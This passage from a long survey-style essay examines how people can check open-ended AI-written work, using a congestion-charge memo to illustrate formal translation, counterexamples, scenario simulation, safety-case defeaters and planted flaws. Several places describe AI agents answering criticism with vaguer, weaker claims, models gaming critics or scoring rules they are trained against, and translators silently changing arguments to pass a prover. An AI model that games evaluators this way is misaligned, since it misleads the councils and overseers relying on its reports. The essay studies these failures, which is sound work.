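During those six days, the agents had AI reviewers criticise their drafts, and the reviewers raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings and carrying on. A writer can answer criticism much more easily with a caveat than with a new experiment. When "the charge will cut traffic" becomes "the charge may cut traffic under some conditions", S1 moves much closer to S0. The criticisms were right, but answering them this way probably produces a paper that claims less.

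Two case studies from one summer can show a gap but not that it is growing. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported newer results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The gap therefore remains, but the best models' scores for grading conceptual arguments had been rising since late 2024, so open-ended performance is improving.

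This evidence that models do poor open-ended work is also awkward for the sceptics, because it depends on somebody having recognised the work as poor. The authors in the experiment did so easily, but they had spent months on the same questions. A council reading a traffic memo usually has nobody who has studied the question that closely.

### What the other side can say

Bowkis and colleagues, who are among the sceptics, acknowledge that iteration, with feedback from the world, corrects undetected errors in most domains, well in physics and less well in psychology. They consider safety research an exception because a wrong assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Their argument is weaker for ordinary policy than for safety assessments. A council can usually abolish a charge that doesn't work, and although it loses a year or two and the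 money for the cameras, it can still learn from the mistake. The argument is stronger for policies that are hard to reverse.

People also often notice bad work later, when they try to use it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes two experiments in which reviewers judged research ideas from a language model more novel than those of human researchers. When experts carried out the ideas, the advantage disappeared, and reviewers preferred the finished human projects. The first reviews alone would have been misleading, but correcting them required carrying out the projects, which takes far more work than reading proposals. The correction also comes too late for a training run that has already rewarded the attractive ideas.

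A check can also be useful without being conclusive. Suppose half of 100 memos are empty, and a critic flags 60% of the empty ones and 10% of the others. Then 20 empty memos and 45 substantial ones pass, so the share of empty memos falls from 50% to 31%. That helps a council with many memos to read, but it is much less useful against a writer who can keep submitting new versions. If the critic's verdicts were independent, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one of ten versions of an empty memo passes.

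Bowkis and colleagues don't regard the problem as hopeless, and one of their proposals is a way to measure informativeness. An agent would condense a large body of research into a few new outputs, and the score would be how well a second agent, seeing only those outputs, could predict the conclusions of the original research. Outputs that contained only claims like S0 would score badly, because nobody could predict anything from them. However, the score measures agreement with the original research, whether or not that research is right. If all four traffic studies rely on the same faulty model, the highest-scoring summary will reproduce the fault.

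### Seven disputed questions

Those who would translate arguments into logic, grade them, or score their predictions disagree with the sceptics, and often with each other, about the following:

1. **Does a formal translation keep the meaning of an argument?** A solver can rank S3 above S0 beyond dispute, but the ranking is about formulas. Sceptics suspect that the hard judgement has merely moved to the translator, where fewer people will see it.
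2. **Can anyone confirm a counterexample to a policy, a design or a definition?** For a program, running it on [3, 5] ends the argument. A city where a charge failed may or may not be a fair comparison.
3. **Do planted flaws show whether an evaluator catches real ones?** Carlsmith suggests putting subtle mistakes into arguments to test methods of checking them. The people who plant the mistakes have to think of them first, which may make them unlike the mistakes that matter.
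4. **Do comparisons of rival answers reward content or presentation?** Two memos side by side may reveal what one of them leaves out, or just which is better written.
5. **Can overlap between independent answers measure information?** Answers that agree may have found the same truth or inherited the same error.
6. **Do forecasts show what an explanation adds?** An analyst can predict traffic well and still be wrong about why it falls.
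7. **Do the substitutes hold up when developers train models against them?** A critic, a debate or a scoring rule that works on today's memos may stop working once models have had thousands of attempts at satisfying it.

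## Does a formal translation keep the meaning of an argument?

Suppose the memo on the congestion charge argues: "A charge cuts traffic only in cities with good buses. Our city has good buses. So a charge will cut traffic here." This is invalid, because the first sentence makes good buses necessary but not sufficient. Write B(x) for "city x has good buses" and C(x) for "a charge would cut traffic in x". The first sentence means that C(x) → B(x) for every city x. If a translator reverses the implication and writes B(x) → C(x), a solver will prove the conclusion. The proof contains no error, but it relies on a premise the analyst never stated.

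Other small words in a memo carry the same risk:

| Sentence in the memo | Mistranslation |
|---|---|
| "A charge cuts traffic **only** in cities with good buses" | A charge cuts traffic in every city with good buses |
| "Charges have cut traffic in **some** cities" | Charges have cut traffic in all cities |
| "The charge **may** cut traffic" | The charge will cut traffic |

All three mistakes make the memo look stronger than it is. The last one also undermines the ranking by strength, because it turns a claim close to S0 into S1. An Entailment Graph can't correct a mistake that every candidate formula contains.

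### Checking a translation without a correct one

Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, study how far imperfect checks can replace a correct formula. They use four criteria:

- **Grounding**: every symbol traces back to the source, its context or a standard definition.
- **Statement faithfulness**: each formal statement means the same as its source sentence.
- **Coverage**: every key claim in the source has a formal counterpart.
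- **Inference**: no step between the premises and the conclusion is missing.

The reversed implication fails on statement faithfulness. A translation that left out the sentence about buses would fail on coverage.

A language model drafts the translation. A proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, looks for errors of form, and LLM judges compare the draft with the source. If a check fails, the model revises the part at fault, up to five times, stopping at the first version that passes every check.

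The judges make two kinds of mistake. The false-positive rate f is the share of correct translations that a check rejects, and the false-negative rate m is the share of wrong ones that it passes. Let c be the share of problems on which the loop returns a correct translation that passed everything, and w the share on which it returns a wrong one that passed everything. If we add another check, with f and m measured on what the loop returned before, the new pass-but-wrong rate w′ satisfies

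m·w ≤ w′ ≤ w + c·f.

With w = 0.10, c = 0.60, f = 0.05 and m = 0.40, the loop without the new check returns 100 wrong translations and 600 correct ones for every 1,000 arguments, and the other 300 never pass. The new check misses 40 of the wrong ones, which the loop still returns unchanged, so w′ is at least 0.04. The other 60 go back for revision, along with 30 correct ones that the check wrongly rejects. In the worst case, all 90 come back as wrong translations that pass, which brings the total to 130 and w′ to 0.13. The 300 that never passed can't add to this, because a version that fails the old checks also fails the larger set.

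So an extra check can make matters worse, and it is guaranteed not to only if it never rejects a correct translation. The bound assumes that the model produces the same series of drafts with and without the new check, but in practice, feedback from the check changes what the model writes next.

### Accepted by the prover but different in meaning

Xu and colleagues tested the loop on two sets of mathematics problems, using the proof assistant Lean, and two sets of arguments in English, using another called Isabelle. The contrast is sharpest between ProofNet, with 182 undergraduate mathematics problems, and e-SNLI, with 100 everyday explanations of why one sentence follows from another:

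| Final translations | ProofNet | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the prover | 91.4% | 99.7% |
| Faithful, according to a separate judge | 75.6% | 63.3% |
| Passed every check in the loop | 81.0% | 50.3% |
| Passed every check but wrong | 9.0% | 10.7% |

At least 36% of the e-SNLI translations therefore passed the prover's check but not the fidelity judge's. About a fifth of the translations that passed every check were wrong.

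The fidelity judge is a language model. On e-SNLI, its verdicts matched those of human annotators only 70.2% of the time, compared with 88.7% on ProofNet. It rejected 16.4% of the faithful translations and passed 39.2% of the unfaithful ones. If those rates also held for the final translations, only about 54% of them would be faithful, so the gap may be wider than in the table. This correction is rough because the rates come from 25 annotated drafts.

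An example from earlier work on e-SNLI suggests why the gap is so large. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) describes an explanation that a man and a woman are at the park, which is meant to show that people are outside. Isabelle can't prove this because the explanation doesn't state that parks are outside. A translator can add that fact to complete the proof, but Xu and colleagues' annotators count a fact that the source doesn't give as a mistranslation. Everyday arguments rely on such unstated facts all the time, so pressure to find a proof encourages the translator to change the argument.

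The annotators found that, among 25 e-SNLI problems, revision corrected four translations and introduced errors into two that had been right. In both erroneous translations, the model had added something to the premises, and the judge of statement faithfulness didn't detect the addition.

That judge was still the most useful of those that compare a translation with its source. When Xu and colleagues removed it, the pass-but-wrong rate on e-SNLI rose from 10.7% to 28.0%. Without the judge, c was 56.7%, and on the annotated drafts the judge had f = 6.8% and m = 24.7%. According to the bound, adding the judge should therefore bring w from 28.0% to between 6.9% and 31.9%, and the observed 10.7% is near the low end of that range. The coverage judge did much worse, rejecting 47.5% of the e-SNLI drafts that had omitted nothing and passing the only one that had omitted something.

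### Translating the formula back into English

Few councillors can compare a formula with a memo, but they can compare two English texts if the formula is translated back into English. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to translate a formal statement into English and a second to compare the translation with the original requirement. The first model isn't shown the requirement, since it might otherwise describe the requirement instead of the formal statement. In one case, a function was supposed to remove the first element of a list, but the translation described a list with "all elements except the last one", which exposed a mistake that the program verifier had accepted.

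Amster and colleagues tested this on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four languages. A third of the pairs contained harmless rewrites, so a judge couldn't do well just by detecting edits to the formula. The score averages the share of faithful pairs accepted and the share of unfaithful pairs rejected. A single model given both the requirement and the formal statement, with the same hints about harmless rewrites, scored between 83.0% and 88.9%, depending on the language. Blind back-translation scored between 87.9% and 93.1%. Its advantage shrank with stronger judges. In a variant where the judge also saw the formula, the advantage almost disappeared for the strongest of the four judges, so better models may make back-translation unnecessary.

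Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, translate a rule into logic, back into English, and then into logic again, and use a solver to check whether the two formulas are equivalent. They applied this to 227 rules from the Texas transportation and wildlife codes. A separate model compared each original rule with its back-translation to measure drift in meaning, which was 1.4 to 2.5 times as high for rules that failed the check as for rules that passed.

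The two formulas can agree even when both misstate the memo's claim. Suppose the model reverses "only" in its first translation and makes no further mistakes. The English version will be "A charge cuts traffic in every city with good buses", and the second formula will be B(x) → C(x), the same as the first, so the solver will report that they agree. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that this can happen. The method probably works as well as it does because a rule that confuses the model once tends to confuse it again. Comparing the English version with the memo would catch the reversal directly. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) does something similar for assertions about programs, by checking in both directions whether each clause has a counterpart.

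It also matters whether a mistranslation is stronger or weaker than the original. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) has a judge decide separately whether the back-translation implies the original and whether the original implies it. The paper accepts a translation strictly stronger than the textbook theorem, because proving the stronger statement also proves the theorem. In an argument, only the conclusion can safely be stronger. A formal premise must be no stronger than the analyst's own, or the proof will depend on something the analyst never assumed. When measuring informativeness, even a stronger conclusion is a mistake, because the memo gets credit for a claim it doesn't contain.

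### Filling in missing premises

Most arguments in memos leave premises out. For example, "The neighbouring city's charge cut traffic by 15%, so ours will too" isn't valid as written. Argument reconstruction means writing out the stated and unstated premises until the conclusion follows from them.

*ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) did this for objections in peer reviews of machine learning papers. A language model lists the premises, and a solver checks whether they entail the conclusion. The model then translates the formulas back into English and judges whether they still represent the reviewer's argument. If either check fails, the model tries again, up to ten times. Every final reconstruction was valid, and human annotators rated their faithfulness 4.5 out of 5 on average.

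Perfect validity is easy to achieve, because anyone can make an argument valid by adding the premise "if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion". The benefit to the council is a list of premises to dispute. In the example, the missing premise is that drivers here will react as drivers elsewhere did.

Someone then has to judge whether the premises are true, and the models Ryu and colleagues tested were only moderately good at this. They scored GPT-5's agreement with graduate students on which arguments were misinformed from 0 to 1, penalizing both misses and false alarms. GPT-5 scored 0.22 when it rated whole arguments and 0.48 when it rated each premise. Agreement was lowest on claims that came without reasons, and 36% of the disagreements about these arose because the claim was value-laden or had no support. Newer models may read papers more accurately, but that wouldn't settle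 how to judge a value-laden claim.

Reconstruction can also help identify padding. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) uses a solver to pick out the premises that the proof needs, which would leave out irrelevant details such as the number of tiles on the town hall roof.

The model may repair a bad argument instead of exposing it. Quan and colleagues had a model rewrite explanations after each failed proof, and with the best model, the share of explanations that Isabelle verified rose from 41% to 95%. This helps someone who wants a better explanation, but a council that wants to know whether the analyst's own argument works would learn only that a similar argument works.

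Translators also correct errors without being asked. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 reasoning steps from correct mathematical solutions and had a language model insert an error into each. If a prover could then prove the translation of a faulty step, the translator had silently corrected it. In one case, a translator changed a variable x from a real number to a whole number. This left the premise 3ˣ = 5 with no solution, so any conclusion could be proved from it. Quan and colleagues look for such contradictions by trying to prove "false" from the premises.

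Translators trained specially for formalization silently corrected errors more often than general models such as Claude Opus 4.7 did. Among the specially trained translators, the best at translating correct steps also corrected the most errors on the three harder datasets. Cornish and colleagues point out that their test misses other changes of meaning. For example, a translator that wrote "0 = 0" for every valid step and "0 = 1" for every invalid one would get a perfect score.

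### Checking only the steps that can be formalized

If one bad line can spoil a whole translation, it may be better to translate each step separately and keep the ones that work. In *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026), a language model writes a proof in steps, names the premises each step uses, and answers "true", "false" or "uncertain". A prover checks each step on its own. The method drops steps that fail, but doesn't treat them as evidence against the model. When the model answers "uncertain", the prover tries to prove the conclusion or its negation from the original premises and the surviving steps.

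On FOLIO, a set of logic problems that experts wrote in natural English, this method averaged 88.4% accuracy across five models. The best rival method, which translates the whole problem, reached 83.1%. Across all four datasets, the prover replaced 378 "uncertain" answers, 326 of them correctly. Of the 52 mistakes, 41 came from translations whose premises contradicted each other.

The prover confirmed 93% of the steps, but these problems are designed to have logical solutions. It rejected only 2.8% of the steps that went from "if A then B" and A to B, but between 21.5% and 28.7% of those that restated something or combined several inferences into one. Memos contain many steps of the latter kinds. The method might confirm the memo's deductions about revenue but drop the inference from the neighbouring city to this one, which the forecast depends on.

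### Which kinds of prose survive

Translation works best when the author has already chosen precise terms and spelled out the logic, as in rules, technical requirements and short deductions. ProntoQA, the other English dataset that Xu and colleagues used, consists of artificial arguments that state every rule they need. Annotators judged all 25 of the first drafts they examined to be correct, compared with 11 of 25 on e-SNLI. The arguments in both datasets are short, so the difference is probably due to how much the e-SNLI explanations leave unsaid. Even for the Texas statutes, Amrollahi and colleagues first had to prepare a fixed vocabulary for each legal code.

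A memo about traffic has no such vocabulary. Before a public claim can be checked, somebody must decide which period, population and measure it refers to. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works relevant to formal methods in fact-checking and found none that formally specifies how to make these decisions.

Vague terms also limit how faithful any translation can be. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) defines a formula's faithfulness as the probability that it is equivalent to a reading drawn at random from those competent readers would accept. In mathematics, the acceptable readings are mostly equivalent. But suppose 60% of readers take "traffic" to mean cars entering the centre and 40% take it to mean kilometres driven in the whole city. Then no formula can match what more than 60% of readers understand.

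A formal translation loses more of an argument's meaning when the argument weighs reasons against each other. For the argument "The charge will hurt low-paid drivers, but cleaner air matters more, so the city should introduce it", a translator can write H for the harm, A for the cleaner air and H ∧ A → I for the judgement that the two together justify introducing the charge. The solver then derives I, but the third formula states that judgement without giving a reason for it. If the council later learns that the charge would also ruin the street market, the solver will still derive I, because in classical logic an extra premise never removes a conclusion. Other logics let new facts cancel old conclusions, but somebody still has to decide which reasons outweigh which. Canoğlu and Qara haven't tested their method on this kind of reasoning.

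Causal claims lose their content in a less obvious way. A translator might turn "the charge cut traffic" into "if there was a charge, traffic fell". In classical logic, that formula is true of a city where a recession, not the charge, reduced traffic, and of every city that never had a charge. To express the causal claim, the formula would also have to cover how much traffic there would have been without the charge, which the solver cannot determine.

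## Can a counterexample to a policy, design or definition be confirmed?

To confirm a counterexample, a critic has to show that the case meets the claim's conditions and that the claim is false in it. Suppose an analyst claims that congestion charges always cut traffic, and a critic names a city where traffic rose after a charge began. The analyst can reply that the charge was too small to meet the claim's conditions, or that traffic would have risen even more without it, so the claim still holds. When the claim is about a program, a computer can usually settle both points.

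### Where running the case settles it

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, built an agent that tries to break faulty programs written for programming contests. The programs had passed a weak set of tests but failed the official one. An input that the agent proposes counts as a counterexample only if:

1. it respects the limits in the problem statement;
2. a trusted solution handles it correctly;
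3. the target program gives a wrong answer, crashes, or runs out of time or memory.

The agent never supplies the right answer itself, so it can't succeed by inventing one.

The first condition matters in practice. When Shi and colleagues improved the program that checks inputs, the share of faulty programs that one test set caught fell from 82.18% to 82.08%, because a few programs had failed only on inputs that the problem doesn't allow. Such a failure doesn't show that a program is wrong. In under 5% of cases, human experts had to write the checking tools, because it was hard to decide whether an input was allowed or an output was right.

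Models have become much better at finding such inputs. On REFUTE, a benchmark from February 2025 with the same kind of task, the best agents broke fewer than 9% of the faulty programs. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% and GPT-5-Mini 51.4%. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, DeepSeek V3.2 broke only 23.8%. The two sets of programs differ, so comparing the results with REFUTE doesn't measure progress exactly. The newest models probably do better still.

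The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, implies that a polynomial map never sends two points to the same place if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. In July 2026 the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample that Claude Fable 5 had found. The map's determinant is always −2, yet it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). People had searched for a counterexample for decades without success, but a student can check this one. Counterexamples to claims in prose, by contrast, are usually easy to propose and hard to confirm.

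### Running a policy over many futures

A council can test its charge on a thousand versions of a computer model of the city. Planners do this when they face deep uncertainty, meaning that they don't know or can't agree on the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. In robust decision making, they look for a policy that does reasonably well across many futures instead of the best policy for one. In a step called scenario discovery, they search for the conditions under which a policy misses its target.

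Torres Lahoz, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning*, describe four steps. For the congestion charge, an analyst would:

1. list the conditions the council can't control, such as incomes and fuel prices, the choices it can make, the model that links them to traffic, and the target, here S2's cut of at least 15%;
2. choose 1,000 combinations of conditions, spread evenly over the plausible range of each;
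3. run the model on every combination and mark the failures;
4. look for a simple region that contains most of the failures.

A common algorithm for the last step, PRIM, starts with all the runs and repeatedly peels a thin slice off one edge, each time choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining runs. The coverage of the resulting region is the share of all failures that fall inside it, and its density is the share of runs inside it that fail.

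Suppose 200 of the 1,000 runs fail. The peeling might go like this, with invented numbers:

| Region | Runs | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| Bus capacity grows by less than 10% | 400 | 190 | 95% | 48% |
| … and incomes grow by more than 5% | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| … and fuel prices fall | 60 | 58 | 29% | 97% |

In the third row, coverage is 150/200 and density is 150/180. Each new condition raises the share of failures within the region but leaves more failures outside it. It also makes the region harder to explain, so analysts count the conditions as a third measure, interpretability. The council would probably prefer the third row, which shows that the charge usually fails if incomes rise and the buses can't take more passengers.

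These percentages aren't probabilities. A fifth of the runs failed because the analyst spread them evenly over the possible conditions, including unlikely ones.

A failed run also refutes only a claim about the model. Torres Lahoz and colleagues applied the method to a plan for reducing stress in Copenhagen by adding greenery, and found that dense building, crowding and personality traits such as extraversion could weaken the effect. They built their model of people's reactions from an outdoor experiment in Lisbon. If people in Copenhagen react differently to trees and crowds, the plan might fail under other conditions or not at all.

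Still, a simulation can confirm a gap in an argument. Suppose the analyst took the 15% forecast from the same traffic model and accepts that bus capacity might grow by only 5%. If a run with that growth and other conditions the analyst accepts doesn't produce the 15%, the forecast doesn't follow from the analyst's own assumptions. The forecast may still come true, but the memo doesn't give enough reason to expect it.

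### Futures and populations written by language models

Many policies have no ready-made simulation. Language models can now supply parts of one, but this adds assumptions that someone would have to check.

Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, had one model play five experts on Germany's energy transition. The panel agreed on 15 factors, such as public acceptance of new infrastructure, each with three possible states, which allows about 14 million (3¹⁵) combinations, or scenarios. The panel then scored how strongly each state of one factor supports or hinders each state of another, from −3 to +3. A scenario counts as consistent if every factor is in the state with the highest total support from the others. To stress-test the scenarios, a program changes the scores at random and records how often each scenario stays consistent.

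This can reveal that a plan depends on one fragile assumption. But all the failures come from scores the panel made up, and Ross and Ross accept that the results depend on these scores. The five experts are also all the same model, so they may share a blind spot that random variation around their scores would not correct. A scenario can also pass the consistency test without making sense as a story.

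*WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) simulates a university graduation ceremony with 12,278 agents. A language model chooses each agent's destination and its reason for going there, and an ordinary physics program moves it. Planners can add a fire, close an exit or reword an announcement, then ask an agent why it ran the wrong way. Five emergency professionals who tried the system found weaknesses in their plans that they hadn't recognised before. Li and colleagues present it as an aid to reasoning, not a way to predict what a crowd will do, and say that such open-ended simulations are harder to validate than conventional ones. If agents misread an announcement, planners have a reason to test the wording on real people, but they don't yet have evidence that real people would misread it.

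A simulated population could also miss the most important counterexamples, where people react in a way nobody expected. In one study, daycares began to fine parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late because a fee had replaced a moral obligation. Drivers might likewise feel less guilty about driving into the centre once they had paid for it.

He (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, tested four language models on 40 published policy findings. Across 8,000 answers, the models were right 79.6% of the time. They were right only 39% of the time on the daycare fines and 38% on American right-to-carry gun laws, where He counts a rise in violent crime as the correct answer. When a policy had increased something, 72% of the models' wrong answers predicted a decrease. On counter-intuitive findings where the models had to give the direction of the effect, taking a majority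 vote of ten answers raised accuracy only from 69% to 71.9%, so asking the same model again mostly repeats its mistake.

He argues that intuition is the main cause. Prompting the models to reason step by step improved accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on obvious findings but only 13.8 on counter-intuitive ones. But when the models had to give a direction, they were about equally accurate on obvious findings (68.2%) and counter-intuitive ones (69%). Difficulty varied greatly between cases, and intuitiveness seems to explain only part of the variation. He also notes that researchers still dispute some of the findings, including the one on gun laws.

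Accuracy also depended on the model. On the counter-intuitive questions about direction, GPT-5.2 was right 94.5% of the time and GPT-4.1 43.2%. Newer models may make few mistakes on published findings like these, but they can't have learned the result of a new policy, because none has been published. The crowd in *WhatIf* runs on GPT-4.1-nano, a small version of the weakest model in He's test. Choosing an exit is a different task from predicting the effect of a law, but planners should probably not assume that such a crowd will surprise them in the ways a real one would.

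### Defeaters in safety cases

Engineers who must show that an aircraft or a medical device is safe often write a safety case, a structured argument that links that claim to evidence. Like the council's memo, a safety case can't be run or proved as a whole, so reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might not hold. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) recommend looking for defeaters because people who check an argument tend to see what confirms it.

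*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds by what they attack. Here they are for the claim that a drone's battery will last the flight, and for the claim that the charge will cut traffic by 15%:

| Kind | What it attacks | Drone | Memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Strong wind drains the battery | Drivers have no other way into the centre |
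| Undermining | The evidence | The battery monitor is uncalibrated | The neighbouring city's counters were faulty |
| Undercutting | The inference | Two one-minute flights are a poor guide to an eight-minute one | Drivers here may react differently |

The drone examples come from *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), which sorts defeaters into seven categories by origin, such as faulty reasoning, human error and other operating problems, missing requirements, and sabotage. Reviewers can use the list to help them think of possible defeaters, but it draws on only six published safety arguments and won't include everything.

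The city where a charge failed refutes the claim that charges always work, if everyone accepts the city as a fair case. It can't refute S2, which is about one particular city. But if the memo's forecast relies on a comparison with a neighbouring city, a second city where the charge failed undercuts the comparison.

A defeater, such as "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated", starts as a suspicion that an engineer has to test. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends that reviewers build a small argument for or against each defeater and gather evidence. They can drop a defeater they refute, but if they sustain it, somebody has to change the system or the safety case. They may also accept it as a residual doubt. Until one of these happens, the claim the defeater challenges and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported.

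Engineers can investigate a suspected failure in a design before anyone gets hurt, which is mostly not possible with policies. They can test a battery monitor on a bench, but no bench test shows how drivers will react to having to pay a charge. Even in engineering, some defeaters stay unresolved. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined a safety case for a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write its code. One challenge to the case is that the company might already have shipped products containing harmful code by the time it takes the agent offline. They don't treat every unresolved defeater as proof that the case fails, so a decision-maker has to judge how much the remaining doubts matter.

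Small doubts about the parts of an argument add up quickly. The 2025 paper on confidence gives an example using a fragment of a safety case with seven components. If the components are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires each component to have a probability p with p⁷ = 0.95, or p ≈ 99.3%.

Language models can write defeaters in large numbers, but judging them is harder. Gohar and Lutz (2024), in *CoDefeater*, found early on that models could produce known defeaters for two systems and plausible new ones. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed 171 model-written defeaters for a car's cruise control and for the system that protects CERN's particle collider. Two safety experts had scored each defeater on what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered. Each of these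 parts got 0 if it was missing or unacceptable, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific and reasonable.

The experts' agreement was poor. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. On why the flaws in the cruise control mattered, the experts gave the same score to 42 of 75 defeaters (56%), when chance alone would have produced 57%. Each gave a 0 only once, so they seldom doubted that a defeater offered some reason, but they couldn't agree on which reasons were specific. Specificity is the important part of judging whether an objection is informative. Rohlinger and colleagues trained a classifier on the defeaters where the experts agreed. It may save labour, but it can't determine who was right where they disagreed.

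Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, report that several published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work." Nobody can refute that, because it doesn't specify a condition to look for. They propose a form on which the critic must state what could fail, where, when and why it matters. In their example, a drone's sensors disagree in glare or partial cloud, and the drone switches back and forth between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. An engineer can look for this in flight records. A company can still fill in the form for many trivial defeaters and leave out the serious one, which Gohar and colleagues call defeater hacking.

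### Definitions and the judges' intuitions

A proposed counterexample to a definition often can't be tested. A philosopher defines a concept such as friendship, someone else describes a case the definition seems to get wrong, and the philosopher revises the definition. Whether the case is a counterexample depends on whether people who understand the word would apply it to that case.

Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had language models play both parts for 20 concepts. One copy of a model attacked the definition, another repaired it, and the process repeated. Five human judges with philosophical or linguistic training and the model Claude Opus 4.5 then assessed 60 of the counterexamples. Three of them show how the judging went:

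- A model attacked "A game is an activity done for fun" with a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game. All the judges accepted this.
- A definition of "neighbour" required close proximity, and a model described a rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away. The humans and Opus rejected this, because two miles can be close in the countryside.
- A model offered children's make-believe without fixed rules as a game that the definition left out. Opus accepted it and appealed to psychologists and ordinary usage, but four of the five humans said it wasn't a game.

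On average, the humans accepted 32% of the counterexamples and Opus accepted 60%. Five people each judged 60 items, which gives 300 comparisons with Opus. In 96 of them, the human rejected a counterexample that Opus accepted, and in 12 the human accepted one that Opus rejected. When Opus accepted a counterexample, the human agreed in only 84 of 180 comparisons (47%). When Opus rejected one, the human agreed in 108 of 120 (90%). A model like this could therefore be useful for throwing out bad counterexamples, but its approval is weak evidence that a counterexample is good.

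The humans didn't agree closely with each other either. Kappa between pairs of them ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, and kappa between their majority verdict and Opus was 0.42. This level of agreement is enough to show that some counterexamples are better than others, but not to confirm a disputed one.

Drucker and Mahowald also let three models from different companies take turns for 50 rounds. The definitions grew from 11 words to 95, while their accuracy, as rated by Opus, rose a little in the first two rounds and then stayed flat. Although the models were instructed not to trivialise a definition or merely list exceptions, the definitions still turned into lists of special cases. Two of the three models were already old at the time, so newer ones might do better. Nobody has tested people on the same task, and they might do no better than the models did.

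Over those rounds, the share of counterexamples that Opus accepted fell from 48% to 9%, but by the same judge's ratings, the definitions had hardly improved since round two. The acceptance rate alone therefore overstates the improvement. Either the models had more trouble finding a real fault in a long definition, or the definition had changed in ways that made it harder to attack without making it more accurate.

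### Escaping by saying less

The rural neighbour failed as a counterexample because "close" can mean two miles in one place and twenty metres in another. The same neighbour would have refuted a more precise definition, such as "lives within 500 metres". Vague words protect a claim from counterexamples, so a writer whose only goal is to survive a critic, whether a person or a model trained for the job, has a reason to use them.

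The same simulation of the charge shows what a repair can give up. After 200 failures in 1,000 runs, the analyst could revise S2 in several ways:

| Claim | Runs in which it promises a 15% cut | Failures among them |
|---|---|---|
| S2 as written | 1,000 | 200 |
| S2, except when bus capacity grows by less than 10% and incomes grow by more than 5% | 820 | 50 |
| S2, unless conditions are unfavourable | Unclear | None that a critic can confirm |
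| S0: the charge may affect traffic | 0 | 0 |

If the council counted only failures, S0 would win. The second column measures commitment, and with it the council can see that the first repair is good, because it removes 150 failures and gives up only 30 runs in which the charge would have worked. Coverage and density measure these two effects. High coverage means that an exception removes most of the failures, and high density means that it gives up few successes. The analyst could keep adding exceptions until no failures were left, as the models did with their definitions, but the claim would become too long for anyone to use. The third claim looks similar to the second, but it lets the analyst call any failure an unfavourable condition after it happens.

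A weaker claim can still be precise. In the 2025 paper, Barrett and colleagues contrast "Deployed system does not pose any cyber-risk" with a claim that the probability of harm above a stated amount is no more than a stated percentage. The second is weaker, but evidence can still count against it. The claim in the safety case they examine, "Does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", is harder to attack because a critic who finds a way to misuse the system must still argue about what is acceptable.

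Their calculation of confidence gives a lower score to a safety case that commits to more, just as a judge who ranks memos by probability prefers S2 to S3. A more thorough safety case can therefore score lower than a sketchy one, and the method's developers suggest raising the score by hand to correct for this.

Since a definition has no runs to count, one could instead have several readers independently apply it to the same list of cases and measure how often they agree. If half of them say that "close proximity" includes a house two miles away and half say it doesn't, the definition doesn't settle that case, so the case shouldn't count in the definition's favor.

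## Do planted flaws show whether an evaluator catches real ones?

A council that relies on critics or rubrics could look for what they miss by planting a flaw in a memo that everyone considers sound and seeing whether the evaluator notices. Mutating a program in this way tests its specification. A memo has no specification, so the planted flaw tests the judge or the rubric instead.

The congestion memo could have these mutants:

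| Original | Mutant | Planted flaw |
|---|---|---|
| "Traffic fell in four of the six cities" | "Traffic fell in all six cities" | Contradicts the memo's own table |
| "Cities with a charge have less traffic" | "Charges gave these cities less traffic" | Treats a correlation as a cause |
| "The neighbouring city opened a metro line that year" | Sentence deleted | Hides another explanation |

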